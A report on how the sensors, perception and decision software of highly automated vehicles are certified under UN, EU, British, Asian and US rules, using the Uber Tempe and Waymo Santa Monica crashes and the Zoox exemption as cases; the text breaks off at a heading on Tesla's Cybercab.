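# Certifying the sensors, perception and decision algorithms of highly automated vehicles before deployment

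## What is being certified, and what a certificate would say

A highly automated vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that does all of its own driving for at least part of a journey. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) scan the surroundings, and software uses their measurements to control steering, acceleration and braking. Together, this hardware and software form an automated driving system (ADS). Certifying an ADS before deployment means judging it safe enough, and putting that judgement in writing, before the vehicle goes on sale or carries passengers. A public authority makes the judgement in some countries, and the manufacturer does in others.

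### From a pedestrian to the brakes

One way to see what there is to certify is to trace how an automated vehicle handled a single pedestrian. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle carried a prototype ADS and a human operator who was supposed to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which remains the fullest public account of a failure in the chain from sensing to decision.

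A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. This captures the detail that distinguishes a person from a post, but a single image doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to infer it. Radar sends out radio waves and times their echo to measure distance. It also measures an object's speed towards or away from the sensor, because that motion shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect). Someone walking straight across the road has almost no speed of her own in that direction, so her echo has nearly the same frequency shift as the echo from a lamp post beside her. Radar is also poor at resolving shape.

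Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light, as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe crash explains. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time from sending the pulse to receiving its reflection. A reflection from 50 metres away arrives about a third of a microsecond after the pulse is sent. Pulses sent in many directions produce a cloud of points that shows where surfaces are and their rough shape.

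Perception is the software that turns sensor data into a description of the road and the objects on it. The first step is detection, which means picking out a cluster of points or a patch of pixels as a separate object. This step went well in Tempe, where the ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing about 45 mph and was more than 110 metres from her. Hard braking on a dry road, at around 7 metres per second squared, stops a car from that speed in about 29 metres.

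Classification attaches a label to the object, and this step failed in the Uber crash. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software could not label anything a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. For about five seconds the label alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Tracking, which joins successive detections into one object with a position and a velocity, continued until the crash. Prediction then estimates the object's path over the next few seconds, and it depends heavily on the label because cars, cyclists and pedestrians move differently. Whenever the label was vehicle or bicycle, the software assumed that Herzberg would travel along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car.

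The planner decides what the vehicle does next, based on what perception reports. If perception reports a bicycle staying in the next lane, continuing at 45 mph is a reasonable plan, so the car could have hit the pedestrian even if the planner had no fault. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* recounts that the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then about 24 metres away, too close to stop.

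Braking is the last step, and Uber's engineers had disabled much of it. They designed the system not to use emergency braking to make a collision less severe, and relied on the operator to intervene. They had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

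### Levels, conditions and fallback

The level of automation determines whether a person is expected to take over when the sensors, perception or decision algorithms fail. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a person is driving, with varying amounts of help. The term "automated driving system" (ADS) applies only from Level 3 up.

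At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over. Under SAE's table of roles, which appears in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the system must detect when it has a relevant fault or is about to leave the conditions it can handle, and ask the person to take over in good time. At Level 4 the system can drive without such a person, within limited conditions. At Level 5 it can drive wherever a person could. The technically equivalent international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), gives examples of where such features might work: heavy traffic on a motorway for Level 3 and a geofenced city centre for Level 4. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, describes its system as Level 4. Božović (2026) points out in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* that Level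 5 is still hard to achieve.

A feature's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions in which its designers intend it to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature for one particular neighbourhood in good weather. Fallback is what the system does to reach a stable, lower-risk state, such as a controlled stop, when it cannot go on driving. (SAE also counts a person's takeover as fallback.) A Level 4 ADS has to reach that state on its own, even after a complete loss of power, so an assessor has to examine the fallback equipment too.

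SAE International defines the automation levels by the roles that designers intend for the person and the system, regardless of how well either performs. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can offer a Level 3 feature on the motorway and a Level 2 feature in town. A buyer who sees "Level 4" on a brochure can therefore tell who has to act when something goes wrong, but not how often something goes wrong. Certification is meant to address how often.

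### Approval before sale, or a declaration by the maker

Under type approval, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) applies this procedure to whole vehicles and to systems, components and separate technical units, so a braking system can have its own approval. The manufacturer submits samples, and a technical service, a testing organisation appointed by the authority, checks them against set standards in areas such as braking, lighting and crash performance. The authority must also be satisfied that the factory will keep producing vehicles like the samples. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency calls this conformity of production and states in *What is Vehicle Type Approval?* that no approval can be issued without it.

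Under the American system of self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the rules and then sells it. The regulator acts afterwards, by investigating defects and, if necessary, forcing a recall. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an evaluation five days after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. The manufacturer's declaration covers only what the standards require. Many standards were written with a human driver in mind, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project that reviewed 81 standards to work out how they apply to new designs, particularly vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). If no standard sets a requirement for perception, a manufacturer can fully certify a car without declaring whether it recognises pedestrians.

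### Why a brake is easier to approve

Both systems developed around parts like brakes and headlamps. A regulation can specify how quickly a car must stop from a given speed, and a tester can press the pedal and measure whether it does. The result also applies to similar conditions. A brake that performs well at 50 and 60 mph will almost certainly perform well at 55. An ADS differs from these parts in several ways, and the differences make each other worse.

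Nobody can write down everything an automated vehicle ought to do. A rule such as "Do not hit pedestrians" leaves out most of what a careful driver does. The NTSB found, as quoted by WNYC, that the design of the Tempe car "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Jaywalkers can be added to the list, but other cases are subtler. The NTSB's preliminary account of the Santa Monica crash, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says that a 9-year-old ran out between two stopped vehicles near an elementary school. The Waymo car was going 17 mph where the limit was 25. It braked but hit the child, causing minor injuries.

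In a statement reproduced in School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*, Waymo put the contact speed at under 6 mph and estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Those are the company's own figures, and the investigation was still open when the NTSB published its account. Even if they are right, they don't settle whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a queue of cars at school drop-off time. At 10 mph the braking distance would have been about 1.5 metres instead of 4. But requiring 10 mph beside every line of stopped cars would bring city traffic close to a standstill, and no regulation specifies how to weigh shorter braking distances against traffic delays.

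Much of the perception software, and increasingly the planner, consists of neural networks trained on large numbers of examples. Training sets millions of numerical weights, and no identifiable group of them corresponds to the word "pedestrian", so an inspector has no specification to compare with the behaviour. The network can also respond differently to two images that look alike to a person. So passing tests at dusk and at night gives less assurance about the hour in between than brake tests at two speeds would give about a speed in between.

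The conditions are open-ended as well. In *Testing and certification of automated vehicles (AV) including cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2020), Baldini, a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls complete coverage of all possible driving situations the main challenge and describes the attempt as slow and costly. If ten conditions, such as rain, glare, road surface and the pedestrian's clothing, can each take five values, there are almost 9.8 million combinations, and testing them at one minute each would take more than 18 years. That count leaves out other variables, such as where the pedestrian starts and how fast she walks. Baldini adds that manufacturers will want to update the software after sale, and that each update may need testing again.

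For these reasons, many specialists have given up on a fixed test with a pass mark. The usual alternative is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case report to the regulator, partly because this leaves them free to demonstrate safety in different ways. The drawback is that judging an argument is harder than measuring a stopping distance, and two competent assessors may disagree.

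### Certifying a part, a system or a company

A certificate could cover a component, such as a lidar unit or software that detects pedestrians. It could also cover the whole ADS in a particular vehicle, or the manufacturer's process for looking for hazards, controlling changes and responding to incidents.

A component certificate is the most precise. For a lidar, it might establish that the unit reliably returns an echo from a dark target at 80 metres after a specified number of hours of heat and vibration. A vehicle maker can use that to compare suppliers without repeating the tests. The certificate does not establish that 80 metres is enough, because that depends on the vehicle and its speed. With half a second of processing delay and the same hard braking as before, a car needs about 39 metres to stop from 45 mph and about 97 from 75 mph, so the same lidar would have ample range in town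 but too little on a motorway. Nor does sufficient range ensure that the car will stop. In Tempe, the sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, so a certificate that they could do so would have been accurate, but a regulator could have learned almost nothing from it about whether the car would stop for her.

A system certificate comes closest to what a passenger or regulator wants to know, which is whether this vehicle, with this version of the software, is safe enough in this ODD. It covers the links between the parts, where the Tempe failure lay. Its usefulness depends on which situations the assessors tested. The Uber car might well have passed a test with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but a test with a pedestrian in the middle of the block would probably have exposed the problem at once. The certificate also does not apply to a different vehicle with the same software, to a city outside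 the ODD or, without further work, to next month's update.

A process certificate covers some of this. The NTSB found that, at the time of the crash, Uber's group lacked mechanisms for assessing risk, staff with a background in safety management and proper oversight of its operators. An auditor could have discovered these failings without testing the car. Type approval already includes a modest process check, conformity of production, which concerns whether the factory keeps making the same product. For an ADS, the auditor has the much harder task of judging whether the company would find a hazard that nobody had thought to specify. A favourable finding does not show that any particular car is safe, since a conscientious company can still miss a blind spot in its pedestrian detector.

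The system certificate matters most for the decision to deploy, but it is hard to trust without the other two kinds of evidence. Component results supply many of the facts in the argument, and the quality of the process gives much of the reason to think the argument has no serious gaps. Regulators have been moving the same way. Judging by the meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN rules of June 2026 rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

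Certification starts with the law, because the country of sale determines whom the manufacturer has to convince and when. The manufacturer then turns to the technical standards, chiefly ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for functions that work as designed but are not good enough. It translates a target for overall safety into requirements for perception, and tests the sensors against them in rain, fog, darkness and dirt. Next it validates the neural networks, then assesses the planner and decides how much road driving and simulation is enough. All of this goes into the safety case, in which independent assessors then look for flaws. Once the vehicle is on the road, software updates and real crashes test the original judgement and give some idea of how much a certificate can establish.

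## Approval before sale under UN, European, British and Asian rules

A manufacturer must get approval from a public authority before selling an automated vehicle in Europe or Japan, and governments have been converging on common rules for that approval. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the result as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems.

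### One set of rules under two treaties

Governments voted twice on the same requirements because they belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's type approvals. A vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. The United States, Canada and China never joined that agreement but belong to one from 1998, under which a global technical regulation is closer to a template. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the text. A party that decides it can't must notify the forum in writing and explain why.

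The global regulation has existed since the vote, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into its own law. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object. That seems unlikely, because the parties that voted in June were unanimous.

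### What the applicant submits and who examines it

Under Regulation 185, the manufacturer applies to one country's type-approval authority, which examines the application with the help of a technical service. The regulation covers cars, buses and trucks of every size, and light four-wheeled vehicles. It applies both to systems that hand control back to a person and to those that never do.

The manufacturer has to show that the ADS can perform the whole driving task within its ODD in normal situations, such as following traffic or stopping at a junction, in critical situations, such as a child running into the road, and in failures, such as the loss of a lidar. The handover to the driver in a Level 3 system needs the same care, and the wording on it is still unsettled. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed a series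 of corrections, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. One would require the ADS to abandon the handover and bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the driver still isn't suitably engaged when the transition time runs out.

Manufacturers must provide evidence about the company as well as the vehicle. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global regulation from the UN commission that hosts the forum, lists a safety management system among the manufacturer's obligations. This system is the company's process for finding and controlling hazards, and the authority audits it.

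The manufacturer must provide test results from simulation, closed tracks and public roads, and show that each test environment is credible. For a simulator, this means showing that its results agree well enough with reality. The test results and evidence of credibility form part of the safety case. The authority then runs its own tests to check a sample of the manufacturer's claims. A bad result would cast doubt on the rest of the safety case.

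After sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report certain occurrences to the authority. It must also equip each vehicle to record data about the use of the ADS.

A British paper from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. Until governments fix this, an applicant would do well to agree with the authority in advance on what will count as evidence for each requirement that lacks an assessment provision.

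Another British paper, written with the Vehicle Certification Agency, considers letting a supplier obtain approval for the ADS as a separate technical unit. A supplier that sells one ADS to five car makers could then avoid repeating much of the assessment for each one. But the paper warns that suppliers might withhold information from the car maker and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Someone would still have to assess how the ADS works with the rest of the finished vehicle, including any emergency braking the car maker fitted.

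### What the rules require of sensors and perception

The UN rules require the vehicle as a whole to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and not to create unreasonable risk. They set no minimum range for a lidar and no maximum rate of missed pedestrians. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the draft global regulation avoided any single, bright-line performance metric. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, says Regulation 185 is technology-neutral and covers perception, decision-making and control together.

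The older UN Regulation No. 157, which governs Level 3 lane-keeping systems, originally limited them to 60 km/h and set a fixed minimum forward detection range of 46 metres. The manufacturer declared its range and the technical service checked it on a track. With half a second of processing delay and hard braking, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so the 46-metre minimum left some margin. No single figure would suit Regulation 185, which has to cover everything from a slow shuttle to a motorway truck. The manufacturer instead derives the range from its own ODD and speeds and justifies the result in the safety case.

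The rules are more specific about what perception has to deal with. An annex to Regulation 185 lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals in similar detail. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that Sentient Futures proposed at a May 2026 meeting that the definition of "other road user" should also include animals. Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group put off the decision. The definition affects which objects a manufacturer has to detect and protect, and so which examples belong in the training and test data.

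"Competent and careful" also needs a definition before anyone can test against it. Under the draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the manufacturer explains how it has interpreted and applied the phrase, and no approach is presumed better than another. One company might estimate what an attentive driver would have done in the same situation, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica crash, while another might compare crash rates. These methods can give different answers for the same vehicle because real crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, whom a simulation of an attentive driver excludes.

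Japan has raised the harder problem of assessing "end-to-end" systems, now used by some manufacturers, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. An assessor can't easily tell whether such a system detected a pedestrian and then chose badly, because there may be no separate list of detected objects to inspect. Japan's paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also mentions difficulty reproducing behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. It proposes to identify the issues first and then consider whether these systems need their own requirements. The subject is on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague that opens on 7 December 2026.

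### Why the regulators chose audits over a fixed test

The main reason for preferring audits and a safety case to a fixed test is that a fixed test covers too few scenarios. A proving ground gives repeatable results, but only for the scenarios set up there. *Beyond the Proving Ground* (2026) identifies this problem in tests of assisted lane changing, a far simpler function than driving, and addresses it by measuring the cars with lidar on public roads.

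Software updates are another reason. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) argues that static, one-time approval is poorly suited to vehicles that keep changing in this way. A fixed test would also encourage manufacturers to tune their software to it. If applicants knew that a dummy would step out from behind a white van at 40 metres, they would all pass, and the authority would learn little about how their vehicles respond to a child stepping out from behind a red one.

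The drawback is that approval now depends on judgement, and under mutual recognition, dozens of countries accept one authority's judgement. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to apply to the most lenient authority. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that in January 2026 Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of authorities also applied to those that only receive an approval. The British representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

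Under the UN's cybersecurity rule for vehicles, Regulation No. 155, an authority must share its information with the other authorities at least 14 days before a first approval, and they can comment, according to guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs. For automated driving, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to harmonise audits of management systems and mutual recognition of the resulting certificates. Some scheme of this kind seems necessary if an approval from the least experienced authority is to deserve the same trust as one from the most experienced.

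### Guidance that will arrive after the rules

Much of the practical detail will come from a Guidance and Interpretation Document. According to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), it uses a table to set explanations and examples beside the text of the rules. It covers ODDs, simulation, safety cases and confirmatory tests, among other subjects, and adds no new obligations. The World Forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). By then, Regulation 185 would have been in force for about two months, and the first applicants would have prepared their files from drafts.

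Guidance on AI is further off. A separate UN group is collecting definitions, literature and examples of AI in vehicle safety systems, and its reference document is due before the World Forum in June 2027. Until then, assessors of neural networks will have to look elsewhere for help. Governments have also begun a second phase of work on the rules. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 as the target for intermediate drafts of the amendments and January 2029 as the latest date for the final ones. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, calls the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Applicants should plan for the requirements to change during the life of a vehicle model.

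### The European Union

The EU has had its own rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers Level 4 vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. Level 3 systems come under UN Regulation 157 instead.

Its annexes outline what an application contains. The manufacturer describes the ODD, the sensors and where it has mounted them, the software architecture, and what the system does when something fails. It explains how it selected normal, critical and failure scenarios. It reports the test results and, in a separate entry, their uncertainty. It also submits a simulation handbook, an operating manual and a signed declaration that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

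The regulation requires the ADS to detect and respond to all objects and events relevant to driving within the ODD, including pedestrians, wheelchair users, lost cargo, road works and police officers. The ADS also has to recognise the limits of its ODD, including rain, snow, fog, light intensity and the state of lane markings. This is demanding because fog, for example, may impair the camera that has to measure it. When the vehicle reaches one of these limits, or a failure leaves it unable to drive, it must bring itself to a safe stop. It should normally aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 24 metres.

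The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art. "Unreasonable risk" means a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would create in comparable services and situations. Because this definition concerns overall risk, read literally it would allow a vehicle that is worse than a human at noticing pedestrians at night if it made up for this elsewhere. An assessor should therefore ask for results by type of road user and by lighting condition as well as the total.

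The rules on data require the ADS to record 17 kinds of occurrence, such as the start of emergency operation, a detected collision or a failure. Each record includes the time, the position, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The list does not include what perception reported from moment to moment. From these records alone, an investigator of the Tempe crash could have learned when emergency operation began, but not that the system kept reclassifying Herzberg.

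The EU has so far let a manufacturer register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year, under a scheme that exempts them from certain other vehicle rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting this cap, starting with automated valet parking. The amendment took effect in March 2026 and limits such vehicles to 30 km/h.

Automated parking is again assessed with fixed tests. The technical service places the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, including behind a curve on a ramp, and the car must detect it and stop. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios. Fixed tests are feasible here because a car park is a limited environment and a car at 30 km/h can stop within about 9 metres, including processing delay. But the regulation defines the smallest relevant object as the smallest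 vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies it. A system that could not detect a crawling toddler might therefore pass a test with a larger dummy. An authority can close this loophole by requiring a test object the size of the smallest child likely to be there.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, affects vehicles only indirectly. It treats type approval as a separate body of law, so a car maker doesn't need a second assessment under the Act for its pedestrian detector. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules on automated vehicles. These requirements include training data, record-keeping, robustness and human oversight. How the Commission would apply "human oversight" to a car with nobody in it is unclear. The recitals of the March 2026 amendment, which set out the reasons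 for it, don't mention the Act.

EU approval doesn't give a vehicle the right to drive everywhere in the EU, because member states keep control of traffic law. In Sweden it is illegal to use a self-driving car except for testing, as the think tank Timbro complains in Timbro's *Vem är det som kör, egentligen?*. Italy, too, has concentrated on regulated road tests, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles*. (The vote on Tesla's supervised system that ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) expects, possibly on 15 December, concerns Level 2.)

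### Germany, Britain, Japan and China

Germany acted before the EU. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that German law permits Level 3 driving if the driver uses the system as intended and can take back control at any time, and that a separate 2021 law covers Level 4. Under the 2021 law, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the responsible authority in each state approves the area where it will operate. In December 2021, the federal authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation 157 as a Level 3 system for heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. In 2022, it also approved a Level 4 parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for a garage at Stuttgart Airport. Both approvals were for narrow ODDs at low speed, where evidence is easiest to gather.

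Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a step after type approval, in which the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving. A company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The government plans to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027. A pilot scheme already permits vehicles without a human driver, though operators need several layers of approval, as Mondaq's *Self-driving vehicles take to the road* explains. Waymo, Wayve and Baidu all planned London trials for 2026, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*.

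Japan approved the first Level 3 car to go on sale anywhere, the Honda Legend, in November 2020. The transport ministry examines the vehicle, and since April 2023 a Level 4 service has also needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. Japan is a party to the 1958 agreement and co-chaired the drafting of Regulation 185, so its approvals should follow the UN rules closely.

China is outside that agreement and will not automatically accept an approval from Germany or Japan. At the January 2026 UN meeting, its representative described a national regulation based on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer can therefore expect to reuse the structure of its UN file but will have to meet further requirements. China has begun with limited permissions. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars for designated roads,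 a Changan model in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox model in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

### Has Europe moved the experiment onto the road?

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Magnus Eriksson (2026) of Lund University argues that the EU's rules leave the central problem unsolved. Eriksson starts from the opacity of automated driving. The software is hard to inspect, and some behaviour emerges only when the vehicle meets other people on an open road, so no laboratory can fully reveal it in advance.

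Eriksson finds that European regulators responded by using ODDs to narrow the task, testing the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its parts, and relying more on road tests and surveillance after sale. In Eriksson's view, this last change dissolves the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in a laboratory that keeps expanding. Type approval never resolves the uncertainty, and regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on the market.

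In the recitals to the 2022 regulation, the Commission wrote that it considered performance tests alone insufficient because automated driving systems are so complex. It therefore added the manufacturer's documentation, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in use. It also planned to review the permitted uses regularly. The regulators acknowledged the remaining doubt by including an entry in the application form for the uncertainty of the results.

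Eriksson is right about where the uncertainty ends up, but there may be no workable regime that avoids this. Medicines regulators also monitor drugs after approval, because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. Unlike a patient, who chooses to take a drug, a pedestrian has not agreed to bear part of the risk of a driverless car. This is a good reason to limit how many people are exposed while the uncertainty is large, and to make sure that the approval changes when safety problems emerge.

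The European record is mixed on both counts. The cap of 1,500 vehicles does limit exposure, and the Commission is lifting it first for slow cars in car parks. To its credit, it added new tests before doing so. But the reasons it gives for lifting the cap are that the technology is available and that the cars can now meet the UN rules on steering and braking. It does not cite a safety record from vehicles already in service, although one would expect that evidence at the end of an experiment. In October 2026, four months after adopting the UN rules, governments were still discussing how problems found on the road should affect a vehicle's approval. The Commission's list of candidate amendments that month included an explicit link from monitoring to corrective action and review of the approval, and a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

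## Self-certification and exemptions in the United States

A company in the United States can carry passengers in a driverless car without first showing any federal official how well the car detects pedestrians. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which NHTSA writes. The standards cover features such as brakes, mirrors, lights and crash protection, and none in force tests the perception or the planner of an ADS.

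Waymo's Jaguar taxis have a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, although nobody uses them on a driverless trip. The car can therefore meet the standards that require this equipment, and the added sensors and software need no federal approval.

FMVSS No. 135, the standard for light vehicle brakes, requires a brake pedal, and federal law forbids a manufacturer to sell or commercially deploy a vehicle that does not meet an applicable standard. A manufacturer whose vehicle has no pedal can add one, wait for NHTSA to change the standard or ask for an exemption. Removing unused manual controls can therefore attract more federal scrutiny than adding the software that drives the vehicle.

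### How an exemption works

Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations governs temporary exemptions for commercial use. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* sets out four legal grounds for granting them.

| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship, despite an attempt in good faith to comply | Only for makers of fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year; three years |
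| New safety feature | The feature is innovative and at least as safe as the standard requires | 2,500 vehicles a year; two years |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would not reduce safety unreasonably | 2,500 vehicles a year; two years |
| Equal overall safety | The vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies | 2,500 vehicles a year; two years |

In its application, the manufacturer states the ground for an exemption, lists each requirement the vehicle doesn't meet and explains how the vehicle differs from a compliant one. NHTSA publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and puts the application in a public docket, without the parts the company has asked to keep confidential. Once NHTSA considers the application complete, it invites comments. It then grants or refuses the request and publishes its reasons. To grant it, NHTSA must find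 that the application satisfies at least one ground and that an exemption would serve the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act, the law under which the standards are issued. A company whose application is refused can apply again with new information.

Exemption decisions used to take years. In 2022 General Motors applied to exempt its Origin shuttle, which had no steering wheel, and it withdrew the application in 2024 without getting a decision. In a letter of 13 June 2025, NHTSA (2025) said decisions were delayed partly because applications lacked information and the agency had to keep asking for more. It also said its staff had been trying to write one set of conditions for the whole life of a vehicle whose software would keep changing.

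Under the reformed process, the exemption itself contains a permanent condition that the vehicles remain under NHTSA's oversight. The details go into a separate operational authorisation, which NHTSA can change later. The company can start building and deploying vehicles as soon as it has its first authorisation. If it later wants to enter another city or drive in conditions that the first authorisation ruled out, it asks for a new version. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) argues that this lets the agency assess what the vehicle can do now, without guessing what it might do later.

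That is a sensible way to handle software, but it moves important decisions to a stage with less public scrutiny. The public can comment on the original application. Under the guidance, NHTSA will publish later authorisations as it issues them, but there is no mention of further public comment, even though expanding from quiet streets to fast roads could matter more for safety than the original grant.

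The two- or three-year limit applies to manufacturing, so vehicles built in that period can stay in use afterwards, but they remain subject to the exemption's terms for their whole life. If the manufacturer applies for renewal at least 60 days before the period ends, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides on the application. NHTSA can end or change an exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that rests on misleading information, and anyone may petition it to do so. An interim rule of July 2026 also allows NHTSA to extend an exemption to vehicles built before it was granted.

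A less demanding exemption procedure exists for research and demonstrations. From 2016 to 2025, NHTSA used it to exempt more than 460 imported vehicles with automated driving systems. In April 2025 the agency opened it to vehicles built in the United States, and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, soon used it to carry passengers free of charge.

### What NHTSA decided about Zoox

The Zoox robotaxi has two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals. On 22 August 2025 the company applied for a Part 555 exemption from portions of eight standards, covering windscreen defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, glazing and two aspects of occupant protection. It applied on the fourth ground, equal overall safety. NHTSA asked for more information about the vehicle's design, the ADS and operations before inviting comments in March 2026 (NHTSA, *Zoox*, 2026). It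 then granted the exemption for the period from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). The process took a little over eleven months, which just about meets the agency's promise of "months rather than years".

The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes the conditions of Zoox's authorisation. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times. Its vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an adult. Each month the company must report events such as ADS disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations. It must also tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases. After an incident, it must provide crash data, video and police reports within set periods. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and Zoox must be able to stop every vehicle if the agency finds an imminent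 risk.

These conditions give NHTSA much more information about the ADS than it routinely gets about one in a car with pedals, but they don't amount to a finding that the perception is good enough. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters, in a report carried by Carrier Management (2026), that Zoox's systems exceed "the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". He added that the agency still wanted to be sure the ADS would behave properly. The first statement compares the vehicle with the standards it doesn't meet. For the brakes, the comparison is whether the vehicle stops at least as well under software control as an ordinary car does when a driver presses the pedal. It doesn't cover whether the software will brake for a pedestrian in dark clothing, and NHTSA is leaving much of that question to monitoring.

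A recall the same month gave reason for caution. Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles to update software that might not detect heavy smoke. The exemption allows Zoox to build 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, so the fleet could grow almost fiftyfold before the exemption expires.

### Tesla's Cybercab

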